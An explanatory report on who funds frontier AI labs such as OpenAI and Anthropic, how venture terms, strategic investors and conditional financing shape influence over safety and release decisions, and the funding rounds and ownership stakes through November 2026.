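# Who Funds Frontier AI Labs, and Which Investors Can Influence Safety and Release Decisions

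## What does an investor in an AI lab get for its money?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the best current level. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, the French company Mistral and several Chinese companies. A lab must buy or rent very large amounts of computing power, and pay the researchers who use it, well before the resulting model earns anything. Sales cover part of these costs, and the labs have raised the rest from outsiders in exchange for shares, a promise of repayment, or a mixture of the two.

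Some outside investors in an AI lab get votes or a board seat, some get regular financial reports, and some get only a claim on future profits. Whether an investor could press a lab to delay or speed up a model's release depends on these terms and on what the investor needs from the deal.

### Where the money comes from

| Type of investor | Source of its money | When it needs the money back | What else it may want from the lab |
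|---|---|---|---|
| Venture fund: a private fund that buys minority stakes in young companies | Pension funds, university endowments and other institutions | Usually after about ten years | Growth large enough to make up for many failed investments |
| Crossover fund: holds both private and listed shares and usually enters late | Institutions, wealthy clients, savers in mutual funds | Clients can often withdraw at short notice | A stock market listing fairly soon |
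| Public-market investor | Savers and institutions | No fixed date; it can sell on any trading day | Good quarterly results |
| Strategic investor: a company that also does business with the lab | Its own profits and borrowing | No fixed date | Orders for its chips or cloud services, or the right to sell the lab's models |
| Sovereign fund: an investment fund owned by a state | State revenue, often from oil and gas | No fixed date | Sometimes data centres at home, or access to the technology |
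| Lender | Bank deposits, bond buyers, credit funds | On the dates in the loan contract | Interest, and assets to seize if the lab defaults |

Strategic investors include the chipmaker Nvidia and hyperscalers, which are companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run very large cloud data centres. These investors are unusual because a lab may spend much of the money they invest on their products. A hyperscaler can therefore gain from a lab's growth even if its shares in the lab do poorly.

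### What they buy

Founders and employees usually hold common shares, which carry a claim on whatever is left after everyone else has been paid. Venture funds usually buy preferred shares, which carry a liquidation preference. If the company is sold or closes, this gives preferred shareholders the right to take a fixed sum, normally what they paid, before common shareholders receive anything. *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, the model charter of the National Venture Capital Association (the American industry's trade body), gives an example in which investors hold half of a company's shares and have a preference of $100. If a buyer pays $135, the investors take $100 and the common shareholders take $35. At any price above $200, the investors do better by converting to common shares and taking half.

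A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on set terms, so its holder may have no vote until the note converts. Ordinary debt never turns into shares, but the loan contract may contain covenants, which are promises by the borrower to do or avoid certain things. A lab can also issue shares with no votes, or give its founders shares with several votes each.

An investor's economic stake, its share of the company's value, can differ from its voting power when some shares carry more votes than others. Suppose a lab is worth $100 billion and has 100 million shares. The founders hold 20 million shares with ten votes each, venture funds hold 50 million with one vote each, and a cloud company holds 30 million with none. The cloud company owns $30 billion of the lab but cannot vote. The venture funds own half of the lab but cast only 20% of the 250 million votes. The founders own a fifth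 of it and cast the other 80%.

Such arrangements have become more common. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) cites a study of venture-backed companies when they went public. In the 1990s and 2000s, generally fewer than 10% had share classes with unequal votes; more recently, about 30% have.

### Votes and board seats

NVCA's standard contracts are a good guide to what a venture investor normally gets. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) describes them as the industry benchmark, although NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* page offers them only as starting points for negotiation.

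Under the model charter, in its September 2023 version, preferred shareholders vote on general matters together with the common shareholders. They also elect a set number of directors by themselves, as Anthropic's investors once did with one seat. And they hold protective provisions, which forbid the company to take certain steps without the consent of an agreed share of the preferred holders. The steps are these:

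- closing, merging or selling the company;
- changing the charter or bylaws;
- issuing shares that rank equal to or above the investors' own, or raising the number of authorised shares;
- issuing digital tokens;
- paying dividends or buying back shares;
- creating or enlarging an employee share plan;
- borrowing above a set amount;
- setting up subsidiaries that the company does not wholly own, or selling subsidiaries;
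- changing the size of the board.

Early investors tend to get vetoes over a short list of decisions. According to Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet*, the list grows as a company raises more money, and separate groups of preferred shareholders may get their own vetoes.

NVCA's model investors' rights agreement (2024) has an optional second list, of decisions that need the vote of the directors the investors elected. It covers loans and guarantees, the hiring, dismissal and pay of executive officers, material changes to the approved budget, licences of important technology outside the ordinary course of business, and large strategic partnerships.

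Neither list includes product releases, such as the release of an AI model, but some items come close. A director who can block the dismissal of a chief executive has a say in who makes release decisions. A big shift of computing power from safety research to product work might count as a material change to the budget. Giving away a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, might count as licensing important technology, though selling access to the model looks like ordinary business. These are interpretations of general wording, and a lab's lawyers could contest them.

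A powerful investor could ask for an explicit veto over releases. Delaware, where most venture-backed companies incorporate, changed its law in 2024 to let companies grant shareholders governance rights by contract. But directors who sign or carry out such a contract still have a fiduciary duty to act for the company and all its shareholders, according to Morgan Lewis' *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents and What's Next* (2024).

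A shareholder with a veto may generally refuse consent for purely selfish reasons, but the same duties prevent a director from doing so, even if a single fund put that director on the board.

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. This gives their boards firmer legal ground for holding back a profitable model, but nothing compels them to do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how the directors struck the balance. Public benefit status also doesn't change how votes are distributed. Some labs have added unusual structures, such as the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and then took him back. Safety concerns were among the reasons offered for his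 removal. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), a study of AI start-ups, opens with this episode.

### Information

An investor needs information about the company to object to a decision before it is announced. NVCA's model agreement gives larger investors annual accounts within 180 days of the year's end, quarterly accounts within 45 days of the quarter's end, and the annual budget. They may also inspect the company's books and question its officers. Some negotiate the right to send an observer, who attends board meetings and receives the board papers but has no vote.

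Most of the information investors receive is financial. The company may withhold trade secrets and other highly confidential material, and a lab could easily classify the results of tests for dangerous capabilities as such. Investors promise to use what they learn only to monitor their investment or make decisions about it. A fund that saw alarming test results could raise them with the board or decline to invest again, but it could not normally publish them.

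Foreign investors often get fewer rights, because the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review deals that give a foreigner access to sensitive technical information, an observer's seat or a part in important decisions. NVCA's *Management Rights Letter* (2020) advises that the parties may need to remove such rights to stay outside the committee's jurisdiction. Strategic investors may also face limits, since the company can keep a competitor out of meetings and withhold documents from it. All these contractual information rights end when the company lists its shares, after which investors rely on public filings.

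### The next round of money

Venture funds rarely pay for a whole business plan at once. According to Broughman and Wansley, they usually supply enough money for 12 to 24 months, after which the company must raise more. The model agreement gives larger existing investors 20 days to buy enough new shares to keep their percentage, but does not require them to buy any. An investor that declines withholds its own money and may also deter others, who will wonder what it knows. Broughman and Wansley think this "follow-on leverage" can give a fund real control over a company even if the fund does not control the board.

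No contract limits the subjects on which an investor can use this leverage. A fund with no veto over releases can still tell a chief executive that it dislikes the plan for the next model and may not invest again. A lab with many other willing funders can ignore this threat. The model charter also includes a sample "pay-to-play" clause, which converts some or all of an investor's preferred shares to common shares if it sits out a round.

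Under conditional financing, an investor promises a sum but can withhold part of it unless a stated event occurs. The law firm Foley & Lardner gives the example of a $10 million round in which the company receives $5 million at the start and $5 million when it reaches a revenue target. Such terms were once used mainly in drug development, where payments follow regulatory approvals. The firm now sees them in technology deals, along with more disputes over whether a company has met its target. It also gives the launch of a "version 2.0" product as an example of a possible condition. A similar clause in an AI lab's contract would reward the lab for launching a product.

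### Why a venture fund may prefer the riskier plan

Investors could use their influence to encourage caution as well as haste. The argument that venture funds will favor haste is based on how they earn their returns. Broughman and Wansley cite figures from one large investor in such funds showing that about 6% of investments produced about 60% of the returns. The most successful funds had more loss-making investments than the others.

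Suppose a fund puts $25 million into each of 20 companies, $500 million in all. Twelve return nothing. Seven return what the fund paid. The last, an AI lab, returns 40 times the fund's investment. The fund ends with $1,175 million, $1,000 million of it from the lab. Without the lab it would have $175 million, and its backers would have lost about two thirds of their money.

In this example, the lab had earlier faced a choice between two plans. Under the careful plan, which included long testing before each release, the fund's stake would certainly be worth $250 million. Under the hasty plan, the stake would have a one-in-five chance of being worth $1 billion and would otherwise be worth nothing. The hasty plan would bring in $200 million on average, so the fund's backers should prefer the careful one.

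The fund's managers weigh the plans differently because they typically receive 20% of the profits and bear none of the losses. Under the careful plan, the fund ends with $425 million, less than it invested, so the managers receive no profit share. Under the hasty plan, they have a one-in-five chance of receiving $135 million, which is 20% of a $675 million profit, for an average of $27 million. If the chance of success rose above one in four, the hasty plan would also return more to the fund on average, and the backers, who spread their money over many other assets, would have little reason to object.

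Venture pressure is pressure towards faster growth, larger risks or an earlier exit that comes from how venture funds earn their returns. Broughman and Wansley argue that founders are often more cautious than their investors because most of their wealth is in one company, whereas the older academic view is that venture investors keep founders honest and restrain excessive risks. In Broughman and Wansley's account, founders tacitly agree to take larger risks, and investors let them sell some shares early, leave them in charge when things go badly, and help them to a respectable exit if the company fails. Preferred shares add to the pressure, since a founder who gets almost nothing from a modest sale has less reason to aim for one.

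Broughman and Wansley's evidence is suggestive, because they cannot observe what investors advise in private and so rely on public statements and patterns across companies. One case is Zenefits, an insurance start-up whose chief executive recalled that he planned to hire 20 salespeople and that a venture investor on his board told him to aim for five times as many. The company let people sell insurance without licences until regulators investigated. *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) summarises more recent scholarship, which likewise finds that venture investors often worry less about single losses than about missing an enormous success. But Broughman and Wansley call a business strategy risky when its returns vary widely, and such a strategy need not endanger anybody. Their argument applies to AI safety only where a lab can move faster or grow more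 by cutting back on precautions.

The main reply is that unsafe products also cost investors money, because customers leave, victims sue and governments impose rules. The essay *Radical Optionality* accepts that labs have strong reasons to avoid disasters that would ruin their reputations, and that their voluntary safety commitments partly reflect real concern. The reply is stronger for successful labs, whose investors have more to lose. Once the invented fund's $25 million stake is worth $1 billion on paper, a scandal that halved the lab's value would cost the fund $500 million, and its managers might well ask for more testing.

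It works best for harms that customers notice and courts can price, such as a data leak or an unreliable product. The largest harms could cost more than the company is worth. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who imagines an attacker using an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage when the company is worth $800 billion. If a court awarded the full amount and took the entire company, its shareholders would have covered 16% of the loss.

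## How much of the money comes from each type of investor?

Pressure from venture funds matters only to the extent that they fund the labs. Most of the money promised to OpenAI since late 2024 came from its chip and cloud suppliers and from SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, though the press often describes the labs' fundraising as venture capital. Anthropic has relied more on investment funds. In November 2026, it raised another $117 billion, mostly from the stock market.

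OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026, more than all American venture-backed companies combined raised in any single year from 2015 to 2017. Walker (2026) makes this comparison in *OpenAI Raised 110 Billion Is That Really Venture Capital*, written for Carta, which keeps ownership records for start-ups, and doubts that the investment should be called venture capital. Amazon and Nvidia are not typical venture investors, and their money did not come from the pool that funds ordinary start-ups.

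| Type of investor | OpenAI, October 2024 to November 2026 | Anthropic, all years to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies and chipmakers | At least $80 billion (43%) | $67–82 billion (26–32%) |
| SoftBank | At least $60 billion (33%) | – |
| Buyers in the stock market listing | – | About $91 billion (35%) |
| Venture, crossover and sovereign funds, individuals and others | At most $45 billion (24%) | $85–100 billion (33–39%) |
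| Total | About $185 billion promised | About $258 billion paid |

OpenAI's total covers four funding rounds: $6.6 billion in October 2024, $41 billion in 2025, $122 billion in March 2026 and $15 billion so far in November 2026. Some investors' contributions are secret, including Microsoft's, so the figures for cloud companies and chipmakers and for SoftBank are minimums, and the figure for funds is a maximum. Amazon can still withhold $35 billion of what it promised. Without that money, the total is about $150 billion, of which cloud companies and chipmakers supplied at least 30%, SoftBank at least 40% and everyone else at most 30%. The figures exclude Microsoft's investments before October 2024, which bought it a larger stake than any other company holds.

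Anthropic raised $141 billion before its listing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's October 2026 prospectus. The listing and a private share sale held alongside it raised about $117 billion more, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), bringing the total to about $258 billion. Cloud companies and chipmakers provided roughly $67 billion to $82 billion of that. The lower figure combines about $18 billion from Amazon and $23 billion from Google before the listing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*) with the $26 billion private sale, all of which went to cloud companies and chipmakers. The higher figure includes the full $15 billion that Microsoft and Nvidia said in late 2025 they might invest, because Anthropic has said only that "a portion" of it went into a later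 round. Three makers of memory chips also invested undisclosed amounts, which could raise the figure slightly.

xAI is harder to split, because it now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) puts the proceeds of SpaceX's June 2026 listing at $85.7 billion after fees, but that money also pays for rockets and satellites.

### What counts as money raised

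An announced investment may be only a pledge. OpenAI's first backers pledged $1 billion in 2015 but had paid only about $130 million by 2019, according to Founded's *Backed by Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank*. A later, larger pledge was paid in full. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI and planned to pass $10 billion of that to co-investors, according to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). SoftBank paid $7.5 billion in April and $22.5 billion on 26 December, and co-investors paid $11 billion, bringing the round to $41 billion, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). For most of 2025, counting the full pledge as cash would have overstated OpenAI's funds by more than $20 billion.

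When an investor buys existing shares, the money goes to the seller, not the lab. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, held about 8% of Anthropic from a 2021 investment. Its estate sold the stake to institutions in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that 23.65 million of the 980 million shares in Anthropic's listing came from existing holders. At $83 a share, those holders received about $2 billion. SoftBank had invested $4.6 billion in OpenAI outside the 2025 round by February 2026. Without a breakdown of that sum between new and existing shares, the safer figure for SoftBank's new money is $60 billion.

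Some financing is not paid in cash. The chipmaker Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of the fees that Anthropic owes for leasing chips. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), the contract forbids Broadcom to pay any of this financing in cash, and Anthropic adds the interest, normally 9% a year, to the debt. This is borrowing, so it does not belong in a total of money invested. Including it would raise Anthropic's total by 16%.

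Convertible notes count toward the total only once, when the investor buys them. Amazon invested its first $8 billion in Anthropic this way. Converting the notes into shares later brings Anthropic no more cash, but it changes how much of the company each investor owns, which has confused many estimates of Amazon's stake.

Money is double counted when a tally includes both an investor's promise and a later share purchase that fulfills part of it. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) describes Google's April 2026 promise to invest $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones. Just before the listing, $20 billion remained unpaid. Google then bought $10 billion of shares in the private sale, which counted toward the promise and brought the amount paid to $30 billion of the $40 billion. Adding the share purchase to the original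 promise would incorrectly give $50 billion.

A few investors fit two types. SoftBank invests through a fund, but it is also OpenAI's partner in building data centres, which makes it a strategic investor too. It has its own line above because moving it from one type to the other would change the result so much. Abu Dhabi's MGX and Singapore's GIC are sovereign funds by the source of their money, but they lead rounds alongside crossover funds. Thrive Capital is a venture fund, but it was still buying OpenAI shares at a valuation of $852 billion, after most of the growth a venture fund normally looks for. Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic, is also one of the customers pictured in Anthropic's prospectus. The labs rarely publish what each of these smaller investors paid, so assigning each one to a single type would not narrow the ranges.

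Outside tallies of Anthropic's funding are lower than the total in its own filing. *Anthropic stock*, a page on the private-share marketplace Forge, lists a total of $118.15 billion. It lists $41.29 billion for the May 2026 round, although Anthropic announced $65 billion, so at least part of the gap comes from how Forge divides up or records that round.

The missing money can distort the split by investor type more than it distorts the total. Allocations, a fund administrator, estimated that Anthropic had raised roughly $125 billion, within about 11% of the filing's figure. But it credited Amazon with $8 billion and Google with "over $2 billion", together about 8% of the money. Later figures of $18 billion for Amazon and $23 billion for Google put their combined share at 29% before the listing. Cloud companies often invest through notes and staged payments outside the headline rounds, which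 a tally built from press releases can easily miss.

### The main rounds

The amounts and valuations below come mostly from company announcements. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026) collects those for OpenAI, and AllMind collects those for Anthropic. Except for the listing, the valuations are "post-money", meaning they include the new investment.

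| Date | Lab | Amount | Valuation | Leading or largest named investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Full split not disclosed |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, Series E | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion, later $41 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank |
| September 2025 | Anthropic, Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ, Fidelity, Lightspeed |
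| February 2026 | Anthropic, Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, Coatue |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $15 billion so far | $1.25 trillion | Coatue, T. Rowe Price, SoftBank |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, listing and private sale | $107 billion before extra shares | About $1.5 trillion | Public investors, Google |

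Investors with more money have replaced venture funds as leads of Anthropic's funding rounds. Lightspeed, a venture firm, led Series E alone. Six months later, it shared the lead of Series F with Fidelity, which manages mutual funds, and the investment firm ICONIQ (Anthropic, 2025). A sovereign wealth fund and a crossover fund led Series G.

Valuations also affect influence, because early investors get a larger share of the company for each dollar. A dollar invested in Anthropic at the Series E valuation bought almost 16 times as large a share as a dollar invested at the Series H valuation. Venture funds that invested early can therefore own a much larger share of a lab than their share of its total funding.

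### OpenAI's $122 billion round

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank. By the end of March, OpenAI had added $12 billion from other investors and closed the round at $122 billion of "committed capital" (OpenAI, 2026). But $35 billion of Amazon's money depends on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

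| Investor | Promised | Share | Without Amazon's conditional money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Nvidia | $80 billion | 66% | $45 billion | 52% |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | 25% | $30 billion | 34% |
| All others | $12 billion | 10% | $12 billion | 14% |
| Total | $122 billion | | $87 billion | |

Strategic investors, meaning companies that do business with OpenAI, promised 90% of the round if SoftBank is counted among them. Leaving out the conditional money lowers this only to 86%.

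OpenAI received much less than $122 billion at first. The Information stressed at the time that the total consisted of commitments and that much of the money would not arrive for a while. Amazon paid $15 billion up front. SoftBank split its $30 billion into equal payments due in April, July and October, according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). Even if Nvidia and all the smaller investors paid immediately, OpenAI had received at most $67 billion by early April, 55% of the total.

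Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the round, and adding the full $122 billion gives a valuation of $852 billion. That includes $35 billion that Amazon may never pay.

SoftBank borrowed its entire July payment through a bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with other funds, according to SoftBank's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). A breakdown of the round by investor type lists SoftBank as the investor, although banks supplied the cash for that payment.

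Venture funds could have contributed only to the remaining $12 billion. Shortly before the round closed, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) attributed about $10 billion to "venture investors". The group included Abu Dhabi's MGX, the mutual-fund manager T. Rowe Price, the private equity firm TPG and D. E. Shaw Ventures, an arm of a hedge fund manager, as well as venture firms such as Andreessen Horowitz. More than $3 billion of the $12 billion came from individuals through banks. That leaves less than $9 billion for Microsoft and the two dozen other institutions that OpenAI named, an average of under $375 million each, which is less than a fortieth of Amazon's first payment.

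Venture funds account for well under 7% of the promised money, so pressure from them does not explain what Amazon and Nvidia want from OpenAI. Both companies are OpenAI's suppliers, which gives them their own reason to favour its growth.

### Anthropic's Series H and its listing

Anthropic's Series H, two months later, had almost the opposite make-up. Hyperscalers supplied $15 billion of the $65 billion, or 23%, all of which they had promised earlier. Anthropic (2026) said that $5 billion of this came from Amazon. The other $50 billion was newly committed. Most of the named investors behind it were funds, including Capital Group, Coatue and GIC, but the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also invested.

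Anthropic did not publish how much each investor put in, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $50 billion came from venture, crossover or sovereign funds. The listed investors are mostly large and late-stage, and such investors usually want to be able to sell fairly soon.

In the November listing, Anthropic and a few existing holders sold $81.3 billion of shares to the public, and seven companies bought another $26 billion in a private sale. Google bought about $10 billion of that, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion. Nvidia, Microsoft, Micron and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought the remaining $12.5 billion or so. The banks running the sale also used their option to buy extra shares, which brought the total to nearly $120 billion. Anthropic kept about $117 billion after fees and the $2 billion that went to existing holders.

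Google's and AMD's purchases partly replaced money they had already promised. Zinner calculates that $12.5 billion of the $26 billion private sale reduced, dollar for dollar, what the two companies would otherwise have provided later. Anthropic could use the cash at once, without meeting the conditions attached to the earlier promises, but only the remaining $13.5 billion added to the support already on offer.

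The listing also weakened the leverage investors get from deciding whether to fund later rounds. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October. With the new proceeds it would have about $248 billion, and its contracts require it to pay about $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026. No single fund could soon pressure Anthropic by threatening to sit out a round. That could change, because its commitments over a much longer period come to roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power.

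OpenAI was in a weaker position that autumn. It had postponed its own listing and sought at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation, but reduced its plans when investors sold off AI shares. In late October it was reportedly still discussing raising up to $30 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation with Coatue and investors from the United Arab Emirates (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). The first $11 billion reportedly arrived on 6 November, with up to $9 billion more expected (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). By 12 November CNBC was reporting a $15 billion raise (cited in 24/7 Wall St., 2026, *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*).

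This smaller round relied much more on funds than the one in March. *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), 金融界's Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, lists Coatue and T. Rowe Price as investors in the first payment, and SoftBank, Sequoia, Founders Fund, Andreessen Horowitz and a group from the Emirates as others who joined the round. The amount from each investor is not public. But OpenAI had to accept a lower price and perhaps half the money it first sought, so these investors probably had more bargaining power than the funds that bought small stakes in the March round.

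### Estimates of who owns what

Before Anthropic published its prospectus, outsiders had to estimate Amazon's economic stake from incomplete information. Some put it at about 8%. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, thought this figure was wrong because it was inferred from the gains Amazon reported on its investment. Siegler instead used a spring 2025 filing in which Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and notes at $13.8 billion, and divided that by Anthropic's $61.5 billion valuation to get 22.4%. By June 2026, Nolan was reporting estimates in the "mid-to-high teens".

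The final prospectus put Amazon's stake at 14.6% after the listing, or 23.6% if all its remaining notes were converted into shares, which a cap on its stake currently prevents. The 8% estimate was too low on either measure, and the figures in the teens were closest to what Amazon actually held.

The close match between Siegler's 22.4% and the full-conversion figure is partly luck, because Anthropic issued many new shares after spring 2025. Series F, G and H alone would have reduced a 22.4% stake to about 18%, not counting anything Amazon bought in the meantime. The method was still useful because it showed that any estimate ignoring the notes would miss a large part of Amazon's claim.

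Even the prospectus percentages depend on which shares are counted. At the listing price, Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion, only 11% of *Fortune*'s $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic. The share is probably this low because the larger valuation also counts shares that Anthropic has yet to issue, such as those for employees and noteholders.

Outside estimates were more accurate for Google. Court documents had shown a stake of about 14% in early 2025, and Siegler guessed 13% after allowing for some dilution. Anthropic's preliminary filing projected 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), and the final prospectus gave 13.4%. Google's holding was simpler, and the estimates started from a publicly recorded percentage. Amazon's and Google's percentages don't measure voting power, because both companies hold Class N shares.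 Anthropic issues these shares mainly to business partners, and they carry no ordinary voting rights, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

OpenAI's ownership is still known largely from estimates like these. After the February announcement, Siegler put Microsoft at 23%, SoftBank at 13%, Amazon at 6% and Nvidia at 4%, a total of 46%. SoftBank's figure is reliable because SoftBank published it. Amazon's figure assumes that it pays the full $50 billion. Counting only the $15 billion it paid first, Amazon would own under 2%, and the four companies together about 42%. Microsoft's figure is a rough adjustment of the 27% it held after OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, and it assumes that Microsoft bought few or no shares in the new round.

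If those estimates are roughly right, Amazon's $50 billion would buy 6% of OpenAI, while its $18 billion has already bought 14.6% of Anthropic and will bring more if its notes convert. Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023, when the company was worth a small fraction of its present value.

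## What can Amazon and Google do with their stakes in Anthropic?

After Anthropic's November 2026 listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of its shares and Google owned 13.4%, but neither had ordinary votes. Both companies also rent computing power to Anthropic, sell its Claude models to their own customers and make competing models. These business ties give them more influence than their shares do. Most of that influence is steady pressure on Anthropic to keep growing, and there is no public sign that either company has used it to affect a particular release.

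### What the shares allow

The two percentages leave out the extra shares the banks bought when the listing closed. Anthropic (2026) reported 147 million of these shares, and counting them lowers Amazon's stake to about 14.5% and Google's to about 13.3%.

Amazon's and Google's Class N shares carry the same claim on profits as the Class A shares sold to the public. According to Anthropic, when a holder sells Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A buyer of Amazon's stake would therefore get votes that Amazon never had.

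Even if every non-voting Class N share carried a vote, Amazon and Google together would cast about 14% of the total, too little to control Anthropic. A company owned by Anthropic's co-founders casts 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust separately elects four of the seven directors. Lichtenberg compares the arrangement to Microsoft's 1997 rescue of its rival Apple, in which Microsoft also took non-voting shares.

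Because Amazon and Google have no votes, they are also left out of some disclosures. Anthropic's lists of principal shareholders and related parties cover only holders of voting shares. *Adding it Up*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), points out that the sections meant to show dealings with insiders therefore omit Anthropic's largest business relationships. Anthropic describes those relationships elsewhere in the prospectus, but readers have to piece them together.

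A shareholder without votes can still sell its shares. Amazon holds 1.94 billion shares, and only 1.13 billion were sold in the listing, so a quick sale by Amazon would probably push the price down sharply. That would hurt Anthropic's employees and make the company's next share sale harder. It would also hurt Amazon, which would be selling as the price fell.

### Amazon's notes and the 12% cap

Just before the listing, Amazon still held $6.2 billion of the convertible notes it had bought in 2023 and 2024. The notes pay no interest and convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year of the note, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors calculated from the final prospectus that the notes convert into 1.84 billion shares (*Anthropic, Adding it Up*, 2026). At the listing price of $83, those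 shares were worth $152.8 billion, about 25 times what Amazon had lent.

Amazon converted only enough notes at the listing to receive 293 million shares. Its contract caps conversions so that they cannot take its holding above 12% of Anthropic. Amazon could have waived the cap but chose not to. The remaining notes became "rollover notes", which convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap.

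The 12% cap seems to contradict Amazon's 14.6% stake, but the contract probably measures the cap against a larger number of shares than the 13.2 billion outstanding after the listing. Excluding the notes, Amazon had about 1.64 billion shares from preferred stock, which was already 12.4% of that total. If the cap used this total, Amazon could not have converted any notes.

If Amazon converted as many notes as the cap allowed, the cap must be based on a total of about 16.1 billion shares. By Cape Fear Advisors' count, Anthropic would have about 18.1 billion shares if it issued all the shares it may owe to employees, Amazon and others. The lower total would fit a formula that counts only some of these future shares.

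Amazon probably can't put much pressure on Anthropic by asking for repayment of its notes. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon can take cash when the notes mature or subtract the debt from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. Either way, it would recover at most $6.2 billion and give up the shares that the remaining notes convert into, which are worth about $128 billion. Repayment would make sense only if Anthropic's share price fell by more than 90%.

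Anthropic records the notes as a debt at their current value, so its reported losses grow when its valuation rises. In the first nine months of 2026, this produced a non-cash charge of $94.3 billion. At the end of September, Amazon valued the notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion.

Google has a similar cap of 14.99%, which it can also waive. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic would have issued Google a note for any part of its share purchase at the listing that exceeded the cap. Google stayed below the cap and received only shares.

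A cap that the investor can lift does little to protect Anthropic. It may benefit the investors more, by sparing them the accounting or regulatory duties that come with a larger holding.

### Money that depends on targets

Before the listing, Google, Amazon and AMD had together promised up to $40 billion that Anthropic could collect only if it met certain conditions. The private sale turned $12.5 billion of this into immediate cash, leaving up to $27.5 billion still conditional.

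| Investor | Still available | Main condition | Could a delayed release hold up the money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | Revenue over the previous twelve months | Yes, if revenue is close to the target |
| Amazon | $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Computing capacity under its contracts with Anthropic | Only if Anthropic also slows its expansion |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | Delivery and deployment of AMD's chips | Only if the chips go undeployed |

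Google's condition has the clearest link to releases. Anthropic can request the money until December 2030, but Google may defer payment if Anthropic misses its revenue targets. According to Zinner, Anthropic says it has exceeded the targets in the past. Some of the money also depends on conditions in Anthropic's computing contracts with other companies.

Suppose a lab earns $5 billion a month from its existing models, and a new model would add $1 billion a month. If it releases the model at the start of the year, it earns $72 billion that year. If it spends three more months on testing, it earns $69 billion, about 4% less. A revenue target of $60 billion would not affect its decision, but with a target of $70 billion, the delay would put Google's payment at risk. Rijo found that Anthropic blacked out the targets in the contracts it published, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer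 to Anthropic's.

Amazon's condition concerns computing capacity, so its payments would still fall due if a model sat in testing for months while new data centres opened on schedule. A broader slowdown, in which Anthropic put off taking new capacity, could delay them. According to Amazon's accounts, as quoted by AllMind, the offer expires 30 months after a "liquidity event". If the listing counts as one, Anthropic has until about May 2029.

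AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic met milestones for receiving and deploying AMD's chips. Anthropic could use the chips to run existing models or safety experiments, so it could meet the milestones without releasing anything new. AMD's $2.5 billion purchase at the listing also replaces the first $2.5 billion of purchases tied to the milestones. The early milestones bring in no new money, so Anthropic has less reason to rush to meet them.

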